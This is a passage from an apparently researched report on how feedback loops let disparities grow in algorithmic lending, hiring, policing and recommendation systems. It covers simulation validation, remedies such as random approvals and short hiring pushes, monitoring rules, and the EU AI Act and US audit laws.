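Researchers who simulate organ transplants have more developed methods for validating their simulations. Hospitals cannot easily test a new national rule for distributing organs, so simulation has become a standard way to compare policies, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. To check a simulation, researchers usually run it for a past period under the rules in force at the time and compare the results with the records.

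*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* simulated the years 2006 to 2017 using more than 35,000 patient records. The model closely reproduced the size of the waiting list, the number of transplants and the number of patients who left the list, apart from some discrepancies in the first two years. The researchers then simulated removing a programme for patients over 65, and those patients waited longer. The historical match supports the model of the existing system, but no record could confirm this prediction because Germany had not removed the programme.

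*simKAP*, an Australian simulator of kidney allocation, shows why people's responses need to be measured separately. When it followed only the official allocation rules, it distributed 45% of kidneys through the national scheme and 55% through state schemes. The real split was 25% to 75%. Adding the decisions that doctors and patients make about offered kidneys brought the simulation closer to reality.

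Matching past records is also weaker evidence for a simulator when the records cover only a few years. Over that time, steady and accelerating growth in a gap look almost the same, so a simulator could match the records under either assumption, but the forecasts for year ten would be very different. A better test is to fit the simulator to the early years and compare its forecast with later ones, preferably years that follow a change in policy.

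FairSense has not had a test of either kind. In their paper, She and colleagues say they did not validate its results against the real world and know of no suitable data for doing so. They instead cite its agreement with the lending model of Liu and colleagues (2018) and the policing model of Ensign and colleagues. But they took much of FairSense's lending and policing environments from those works, so the agreement mostly shows that FairSense implements similar assumptions consistently.

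### A simulated effect that researchers later tested

In research on recommender systems, an experiment followed a simulation. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a mathematical model and simulations to study whether recommendations make sales more or less diverse. They found that recommenders could lead each person to explore more while concentrating total sales on fewer products, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* recounts.

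*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) then examined a randomised experiment on the website of a large North American retailer. The experiment covered 82,290 products and about 1.1 million users, according to Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations reduced sales diversity, as in the simulation.

The experiment supports the direction of the simulated effect for that kind of recommender, but it doesn't support a forecast of the effect's size over many years. The direction can also differ between systems. In Netflix's 2025 trial, improvements to the recommender spread viewing more widely. Both experiments measured concentration among products or titles, not a disparity between groups of people.

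None of the lending or policing simulations described here has had a comparable test. A lender could run one by recording a simulator's forecasts before changing its lending rule, such as the approval gap and the number of applications from each group after one, two and three years. It would also need to approve a random selection of borderline applicants and track whether they, and others in their group, applied again. The lender could then use those records to replace the guess in Eutopia's application equation with an estimate, and compare the later gaps with the forecasts to see whether the simulator had left out something important.

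## Ways to stop disparities from growing

A lender that expects a gap to widen can change what data it collects, what goal it sets for its model, when it gives a group special help, or how it supervises the deployed system. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* points out that a one-off correction leaves the feedback in place. A lasting remedy therefore has to weaken the feedback or keep counteracting it.

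### Approving some people at random

Exploration changes what the system observes, as do the patrol-record filter and the variety bonus described earlier. The lender in the earlier example had records showing a 10% error rate for both groups, although a fifth of the people it refused in group A and half of those in group B would have repaid. If it approved about 40 refused applicants at random in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%, it would need to approve about 1,100 in each group.

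If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, those 80 random loans lose 180 on average, more than a third of the 500 the lender earns on its 1,000 ordinary loans. Exploration costs small lenders a larger share of their profit because precision depends on the number of random approvals and hardly at all on their share of the business. A lender a hundred times as large would need the same 80 loans and lose less than 1% of its profit.

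*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers Monedo had accepted in the usual way. The random loans therefore produced about 530 more bad debts than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. At those rates, roughly 73% to 84% of the people it would normally have refused fell at least three months behind, so it was right to refuse most of them but wrong about a substantial minority.

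The random loans also let Kozodoi and colleagues measure the error in the usual tests. When they tested scoring models only on accepted customers, their estimates of the AUC were typically off by 0.12. A method that filled in the missing outcomes using existing scores cut that error to 0.01. A lender could pay for one random sample, use it to check such a method, and then rely on the method for a while. The study did not compare groups of borrowers, so it doesn't show whether the random loans would have narrowed a disparity.

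To limit a lender's losses, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, propose capping both how often it approves applicants below its cut-off and how far below it goes. They prove that this can correct biased estimates if the distribution of scores has a single peak. They also suggest cheaper tests, such as a very small loan or an internship, but these are less reliable because someone may repay a small loan and default on a large one.

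Suppose 90% of the people who would repay a full loan would also repay one a tenth of the size, and 50% of those who would default on the full loan would repay the small one. The 30-point difference between the groups' repayment rates then shrinks to 12 points. To detect it, the lender needs about 250 small loans in each group instead of 40 full ones, but loses less than a quarter as much money. The main drawback is that this takes longer, and the gap may keep growing while the lender waits.

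Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran a large live test of exploration in a recommender by reserving places for new and rarely watched videos on a Google short-video platform. They split both the users and the videos between the old system and the new one to keep the two systems separate. Over three months, about 50% more videos reached high levels of engagement under the new system, counting only engagement after a video had left the reserved places. The researchers didn't report whether some groups of creators gained more than others.

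The short-term loss in performance from exploring can be small. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a debt collection simulator, exploring in 8% of decisions lowered the performance score by about 0.5%, although the researchers had not evaluated the full effect on the cash collected.

### Who bears the cost of learning

The ethical objection is that exploration uses one person to learn something that helps others. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) warns that random loans could severely harm people who can't afford them. The burden can also fall unevenly. If a lender explores only among refused applicants, the group it refuses most often gets most of the risky loans. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes research in which the burden on one group rose when the system learned about that group and a majority group together, even though it learned faster overall.

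*Clip-OGD* (2023) proves that no experimental design can both give as many people as possible the best treatment and measure the difference between treatments as precisely as possible. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) notes that patients may still suffer if doctors always choose the treatment that currently looks best, because the doctors then learn more slowly.

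Some designs answer part of the objection. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) describes a policy that always approves people whom the model expects to repay and randomises only among the others, so randomising never denies a loan to someone who would otherwise get one. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) suggests giving every applicant a small loan at first and later only becoming more generous, so no later applicant gets worse treatment than a similar earlier one. This works only if repayment of small loans predicts repayment of large ones well enough. A lender could also promise not to report defaults on its trial loans, but borrowers who knew that might repay less often, which would spoil the measurement.

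Bail is harder because the risks fall on different people. If a court releases a defendant at random, a future victim may be harmed by an experiment they never agreed to. If it randomly detains someone a judge would have released, the defendant loses their freedom for the sake of data, which is much harder to defend. Comparing strict and lenient judges, as with the loan officers earlier, avoids both problems. If every judge would detain a defendant, the court may have to accept never knowing what that defendant would have done if released.

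### Making later outcomes part of the goal

A lender can also require that its model's decisions lead to acceptable outcomes later on. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF, an algorithm that enforces this requirement without a theory of how decisions affect people. ELF needs past records that include a later outcome, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision.

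ELF uses part of the records to choose a new model and the rest to test it. Since the later outcomes come from decisions made with the old model, it weights each one by

weight = (new model's chance of making that decision) / (old model's chance of making it)

If the old model approved people like a given borrower 20% of the time and the new model would approve them 60% of the time, ELF counts that borrower's later savings three times. ELF then calculates a cautious estimate of how each group would fare. If that estimate falls short of the requirement, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. If the user sets a tolerance of 10%, then under the method's assumptions ELF has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks the requirement.

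Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care. The models predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and were required to leave neither Black nor White people worse off than under the existing model. In 500 trials with a 10% tolerance, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. The comparison methods, which enforced ordinary fairness rules, always broke it for Black people. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods. With 4,096 records, ELF found a solution 91% of the time.

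The later outcomes in this test were artificial. Each positive prediction raised a person's outcome by 0.9, whether or not the prediction was correct, and the rest of the outcome was random. The requirement therefore amounted to giving each group at least as many positive predictions as before. ELF had to learn this from the data, which is an achievement, but the effects of real decisions are unlikely to be so simple.

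The requirement also does not stop a gap from growing. If the better-off group's savings rise by 5 points and the other group's by 1, neither is worse off, but the gap grows by 4 points. A lender worried about disparities would have to limit the gap itself.

ELF's guarantee fails in some of the conditions where feedback matters most. It assumes that the world hasn't changed since the lender collected the records, which must be at least two years old if the outcome takes two years to appear. It also assumes that a decision affects a person in the same way whichever model made it, so it can't account for applicants competing with one another. Like SELLF, ELF can't assess decisions that the old model never made, so a bank with a fixed cut-off has to make some loans below the cut-off before it can use ELF to evaluate such loans.

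Reinforcement learning, which learns by trying actions and tracking their later rewards, can handle many rounds of decisions. Gohar and colleagues describe a rule called return parity, which limits the difference between two groups' total expected rewards over time. But a total can hide disparities that later reverse. If one group is 10 points behind for five years and 10 points ahead for the next five, an undiscounted total shows no difference, even though the group's early applicants were worse off.

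Like SELLF, the lending algorithm described earlier, these methods need careful tuning and a great deal of trial and error. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* reports that a poorly chosen penalty can make SELLF approve too many people and create a different disparity, in accuracy. The results of the outcome-based lending simulations described earlier also depended heavily on which outcome the lender rewarded.

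Companies can pursue long-term goals in practice. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that in a live test at Spotify, recommendations chosen to increase long-term listening time, not fairness, raised podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7%.

### When a short, strong push works better

The timing of a remedy matters if a group can get stuck at a disadvantage. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* (Baek and Makhdoumi) models a firm that judges applicants more accurately when it has recently hired from their group. Skills have the same distribution in every group, but the firm observes each applicant's skill with some error. When the error is large, the firm sensibly treats everyone in the group as close to average, so few meet a high hiring standard. The firm then learns little about the group and judges its next applicants less accurately.

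In symbols, the firm hires a share q of a group and has an error variance of σ²:

q = the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds τ√(1 + σ²)

next round's σ² = 1/(P·q)ᵇ

Here τ is the hiring bar, P is the size of the group, and b sets how quickly hiring reduces the error. Suppose τ = 1, P = 20 and b = 1, so a firm with perfect information would hire 15.9% of the group. The table follows two such groups, which differ only in that the firm starts out slightly better at judging group A.

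| Round | Share of group A hired | Share of group B hired |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 8.7% | 0% |
| Long run | 11.6% | 0% |

The dividing line is at about 1.2%. Above it, each round of hiring teaches the firm enough to hire more people in the next round, while below it the firm forgets faster than it learns. Near the line, a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.3 each round.

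Suppose someone wants to help group B. If the firm hires 1% of the group for ten rounds, the share hired falls to 0.7% when the programme ends and soon returns to zero. If it hires 2% for a single round, it hires 3.1% in the next round without further help, and the share keeps rising towards 11.6%. The short programme requires a fifth as many hires. It succeeds because 2% is above the level at which the share starts to grow without help, so a long programme at 2% would succeed too.

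Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that refitted a model each round to its latest hires. The firm aimed to hire 30% of applicants, but after 100 rounds it was hiring either nobody or 20% to 25% of them. The researchers note that this result depends on a common statistical technique that pulls predictions towards zero when data are scarce.

The advice to push hard and briefly depends on several features of the model:

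- If the group is too small or the bar too high, there is no good state to reach. With P = 10 in the example, hiring returns to zero after any temporary push, and only permanent support helps.
- If the firm can judge a group reasonably well from its experience with other groups, its error may never be large enough to trap anyone. The group then recovers without help.
- If the firm forgets slowly, one round is too short. Suppose each round changes only a tenth of the firm's error variance, which starts at 20. Even hiring everyone once would leave it at 18, far above the dividing line of about 4. Hiring 10% of the group would have to continue for 17 rounds.
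- If old data never lose their value, one hire a round for 100 rounds teaches the firm as much as 100 hires at once. A gradual programme may then be better, because the firm can stop it if something goes wrong.
- If the firm would hire more than half of a group even with perfect information, poor information makes it hire more of them, and the trap disappears.

Baek and Makhdoumi suggest that their model might explain why, in preliminary data, Black enrolment fell at three quarters of colleges after the Supreme Court ended affirmative action in American admissions in 2023. Decades of affirmative action may not have moved admissions past the dividing line. But enrolment would also have fallen if colleges judged everyone equally well and affirmative action had been making up for unequal schooling. A firm choosing between a short push and a long one would need to know how fast its judgement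 of a group improves with hiring and how fast that knowledge goes out of date, and the model doesn't provide either rate.

### A monitoring rule

However well a lender designs its system, it needs a way to notice when a gap is growing. A rule could work like this:

1. Before launch, choose a gap to track and a limit for it, and give someone the authority to stop the system.
2. After each round, measure the gap. Use random approvals to estimate outcomes among refused applicants, and count how many people from each group applied.
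3. Estimate the factor by which the gap has grown per round over the last several rounds.
4. Pause retraining if, at that rate, the gap will pass the limit before a remedy could take effect.
5. Compare with a few branches that still use the old model. If the gap is growing only under the new model, go back to the old one or retrain on independently collected data, such as the random approvals.

It takes many rounds of data to estimate precisely how fast a disparity is growing. Suppose approval rates are near 50%, the gap is about 5 percentage points, and each round brings 56,000 applicants from each group. After six rounds, an estimated per-round growth factor of 1.05 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way. After twelve rounds, the uncertainty falls to about 0.01.

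The growth factor isn't necessarily the gain, because a gap can also widen through a constant push or a change outside the system. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, propose a way to isolate feedback. The organisation adds a small random amount to each prediction before using it, then checks whether the next prediction for the same case moves with it. Nothing except feedback could connect the two. If the next prediction rises by 0.3 for every point added, the feedback effect is 0.3. For a simple linear effect,

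standard error = natural variation in the next prediction / (size of the noise × √n)

where n is the number of cases. If credit scores naturally vary by 50 points and a bank adds noise of about 5 points, 100,000 customers give an estimate accurate to within about 0.06, and narrowing that to 0.02 takes nearly a million. More noise gives faster answers but changes more decisions near the cut-off.

Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated feedback to a search engine's historical records, so they haven't shown that it works on a live feedback loop. It also misses feedback that passes through a whole group. Random additions to individual scores average out to almost nothing across thousands of people, so they barely affect a retrained model. To detect feedback that passes through retraining, a bank would have to vary the treatment of whole branches or regions and train a separate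 model for each.

### Delay and false alarms

If outcomes arrive late, the lender has to act while the gap still looks acceptable. With a limit L, growth by a factor a each round and a delay of d rounds, it should act once the measured gap reaches

L / aᵈ

Suppose the limit on the gap is 5 points, the system retrains monthly, repayment takes a year to observe, and a remedy takes three months. If the gap grows 5% a month, the lender must act when it measures a gap of 2.4 points. If it grows 10% a month, the lender must act at 1.2 points, which might be too small to distinguish from chance.

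Acting that early leads to false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms from an average of one every 20 months to one every 35 years. But if each check has only a 50% chance of detecting a real problem, waiting for two alarms also raises the average time to detect it from two months to six. A gap growing at 5% a month widens by another 22% in those four extra months.

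The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Pausing retraining for a month does little harm and is easy to undo, so one alarm may be enough. Replacing a model that serves most people well requires stronger evidence.

### Why going back is not enough

Pausing retraining stops only the part of the loop that runs through the model, while refusals go on weakening people's credit records.

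Restoring an earlier model doesn't return people to the position they were in when it first assessed them. By the third year, the woman in the first loan example scores 52%. If the bank brings back its original model, her file will still show a late payment and no repaid loans, so she may well fall below the cut-off again. At best, the gap starts to shrink. If the older model has a gain of 0.95 and nothing else adds to the gap, half the gap will remain after about 14 rounds.

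In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, restoring the old rule after a faulty update may not help at all. If the update cuts a group's hiring rate from 11.6% to 1% for one round, hiring falls to zero even after the firm goes back to its previous rule, because the firm now knows too little about the group.

To repair the damage, an organisation has to find the people affected. It would need to keep the old model, the applications and the decisions so that it can rescore past applicants and invite anyone it wrongly rejected to reapply. That might help someone who still needs a loan, but it can't restore a job that went to someone else or the years spent without it. When harm can't be undone, a slow launch in a few branches helps more than a fast rollback, because it limits how many people a mistake can affect.

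### What has had a live test

| Remedy | Strongest test described here | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration in recommendations | Live, for three months | Gaps between groups of people |
| Random loans | Real loans from one lender | Gaps between groups, later rounds |
| Long-term goals in recommendations | Live | Fairness |
| ELF | Real records with artificial later outcomes | Real later outcomes |
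| Reinforcement learning for fair lending | Simulation | Real borrowers |
| Training for the worst-served group | Real users' ratings, simulated later rounds | Users actually leaving |
| Patrol-record filter | Simulation with real crime records | Live patrols |
| Variety bonus in hiring | Language models playing a game | Real applicants |
| A short, strong hiring push | Theory and simulation | Real firms |
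| Noise to measure feedback | Simulated feedback in real records | A live loop |

Most of the live tests were run on recommenders, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of a user's time and a company can run millions of trials. Lenders, employers and courts have far fewer decisions to experiment with, and each mistake does much more harm. Google could extend its test with little extra effort by comparing how many videos from different groups of creators reached a wide audience, if it had suitable information about the creators.

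## What the law requires after deployment

Most of these remedies cost the company money and mainly benefit other people, so whether the company uses them may depend on the law. Anti-discrimination audits usually compare groups at a single point in time. The European Union's AI Act goes further with a rule about feedback loops, but that rule doesn't apply yet. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and education.

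### The rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4), whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after launch. The provider must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loop with "appropriate mitigation measures". The provider is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a credit score, is a deployer.

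*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets "continue to learn" as online learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. Under this interpretation, the rule treats similar feedback loops differently.

| How a lender's model changes | Does the feedback rule apply? |
|---|---|
| It updates after every repayment | Yes |
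| The lender refits it each year on its own loans | Unclear |
| It never changes, but its refusals weaken people's credit records | No |

A regulator could reasonably count yearly refitting as continued learning, because the lender's past decisions shape the model whether the lender updates it nightly or yearly. A provider could answer that each refit produces a new model, trained once on a fixed dataset.

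Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models still have to deal with feedback if it affects accuracy, because Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's lifecycle. They also point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent". The accuracy requirement gives little protection against a growing disparity. In the radiotherapy example, the model's AUC rose while the survival gap between the two groups of patients doubled.

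### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The article applies to fixed models as well as those that keep learning. Providers use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include managing risks to fundamental rights but set no limit on how far a gap between groups may grow.

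Deployers hold much of the necessary data. A vendor can't see whether borrowers repaid or whom an employer interviewed unless its customers share their records, and Article 72 provides only that deployers "may" supply such data. The article also excludes police forces' sensitive operational data, which could include the patrol records that form part of a policing feedback loop.

Deployers can lack the information too. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona that used a commercial platform to search for candidates. The vendor wouldn't disclose how the platform matched people to jobs, and the agency had no record of the candidates its searches left out.

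The contents of a monitoring plan are still largely undecided. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) reports that the Commission had planned a template for February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The template could include a step in which providers compare groups' outcomes from year to year.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. That duty covers public bodies and some credit and insurance decisions, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that many employment uses fall outside it.

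*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) rated 77.1% of the AI incidents it examined as non-compliant with Article 72. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so this figure shows how organisations behave without the duty, not how often they break it. A study of incidents is also likely to miss slow disparities, since a gap that grows by 5% a month may never lead to a reported incident.

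### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
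| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 72 is in the ninth. But it requires providers to check compliance with requirements that aren't yet in force, so it probably has little practical effect until they are.

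Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If a vendor sells one copy before the rules begin, later copies of the same model are exempt too. A private lender could therefore install a fixed credit-scoring system in 2030 that first went on sale in November 2027, and neither article would apply to it.

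The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does, retraining an old system brings it under the rules, which gives its owner a reason to keep an outdated model. If it doesn't, a feedback loop that runs through retraining could continue outside the rules for years.

### Large online platforms

Most recommenders of videos, songs and posts are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The EU's Digital Services Act covers those on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34, 35 and 37 require the companies that run them to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to non-discrimination, to take steps to reduce those risks, and to pay for independent audits. The EU's 2026 regulation makes these assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into such platforms.

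A yearly assessment could track a gap if the platform used the same measure each time. But the Act doesn't require platforms to keep a comparison group like the one Twitter kept, so an assessor may see a gap widen without being able to tell whether the algorithm caused it.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, and the procedure for requesting unpublished data opened in October 2025. The Twitter and Meta studies described earlier depended on the companies' cooperation. Researchers could now use Article 40 to request several years of exposure figures and a list of changes to the ranking. They couldn't obtain data that a platform had deleted or results from experiments it hadn't run. It isn't clear whether anyone has yet used the procedure to follow a disparity over several years.

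### Annual hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Suppose a tool selects women at 95% of the rate for men in its first audit, and this ratio falls by three percentage points a year. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to each year separately would first find a failure in the seventh audit, when the ratio reached 77%. Someone who compared the reports could spot the decline within a few years, if the tool assessed enough people.

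To measure a cumulative effect, an auditor would need more than a series of ratios:

- the same measure for the same kinds of job every year
- the number of people from each group who applied, to show whether some had given up
- a way to follow people who applied to several employers
- later outcomes, such as earnings, for those the tool rejected as well as those it recommended

The Barcelona audit shows the value of even the first item. It covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. The gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for both sexes, which alone would have shrunk the gap in points, but the relative gap narrowed too. If the reported rates of 18% and 9% are averages for the two sexes, women's rate went from about 70% of men's to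 about 87%.

This is a rare case in which someone tracked a disparity in a real system for five years. The disparity shrank, but Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of any deliberate attempt to fix it. The data can't show whether the cause was the software, the agency's staff or a change in who applied, so the case provides little evidence about feedback.

Results also varied between jobs in ways the totals didn't show. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, not a statistically significant difference. For full-time jobs, however, women reached shortlists at only 76% of men's rate. Galdón-Clavell concludes that regulators should require continuous evaluation alongside periodic audits. She works for Eticas, an auditing firm that could profit from such a rule, but the change over five years supports her point that one audit soon goes out of date.

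Few employers appear to comply with the New York law. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers, only 5% of which had posted an audit. Among the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 80%, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them.

The state comptroller's December 2025 review called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agency has since gained money and staff, and WilmerHale expects it to enforce its rules more aggressively (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). Better enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still cover a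 single year.

### Federal retreat and state laws

American disparate-impact law can make a neutral practice illegal if it disproportionately excludes a group without a good business reason. The law suits gradual disparities because nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Title VII expressly allows disparate-impact claims, and neither document can repeal it, so people can still sue.

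Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Mills reports that since October, Connecticut has required employers making certain large layoffs to disclose whether AI contributed. That rule would not cover jobs that employers never create, because no one is laid off from them. Galdón-Clavell also lists rules in California and Colorado, and writes that such laws generally rely on assessments before launch, at fixed intervals or after particular events.

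### The case against stricter duties

Companies object that continuous monitoring costs too much. The EU accepted part of this argument when it postponed its rules, citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Small organisations also have too little data to detect small disparities. An employer with 500 applicants a year from each of two groups, and selection rates near 50%, can reliably detect a gap only if it is about nine percentage points or more. It could not measure whether a two-point gap was growing by 5% a year, however much effort it made.

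A duty to act on every gap could also do harm. In simulations, *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) found that relying on observed gaps alone led to unnecessary interventions and missed necessary ones. This is a stronger reason to require enough evidence before a company changes its system than to avoid collecting the evidence.

Privacy law conflicts more directly with checking for disparities, because an employer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that recruiters generally can't rely on applicants' consent, because someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse.

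Article 4a, added in July 2026, gives providers and deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias when strictly necessary. For deployers, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, and it applies even if the system doesn't keep learning. It permits deployers to do this work but doesn't require them to.

Article 4a also requires organisations to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends. If feedback continues, the disparity may return after a one-off correction, and an employer that had deleted its ethnicity data would have to collect that data again to notice.

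The hardest objection is that some effects are outside any single company's control. When several employers use the same score and it wrongly rejects the same people, none of them can fix the combined effect alone, and it would be hard to justify holding one employer responsible for the others' rejections.

Holding the vendor responsible would be fairer here, because the vendor controls the shared score. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a supplier of hiring software, is testing whether vendors can face discrimination claims. But vendor liability works less well when different vendors' models give similar results because they were trained on similar data, or when one bank's refusal weakens a credit record that every other bank uses.

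### Who can see across firms

Pooling data would solve some of these problems. A hundred employers of the size described above could together detect a gap of about 0.9 points, provided someone also checked each type of job separately. Large vendors can already do this for their own clients, as the pymetrics study showed, but they don't see applications made through other vendors.

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities come closest to a wider view, because they supervise many providers and deployers. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can also go through the market surveillance authorities to obtain documents created under the Act.

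These documents describe systems rather than the people they affect, so someone rejected by four employers could appear in four separate sets of records with nothing to connect them. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but a provider may have no access to its competitors' decisions. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives other devices and software as examples of what this analysis should include (European Commission, *Recital 155*). This suggests that lawmakers were thinking more about technical connections than about the combined effect of separate employers' decisions.

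Measuring the whole effect would require linking several firms' decisions to later records of employment, earnings or credit. Tax authorities and credit bureaus hold many of those records but not the firms' scores, and Article 4a forbids organisations that rely on it from passing sensitive data to anyone else. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint statistic without showing one another their records. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this technique under the new article.

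No public body in the EU or the United States appears to be responsible for making that link routinely. National statistics offices already combine confidential records from different sources, so one of them could do it if lawmakers required vendors to supply their scores.
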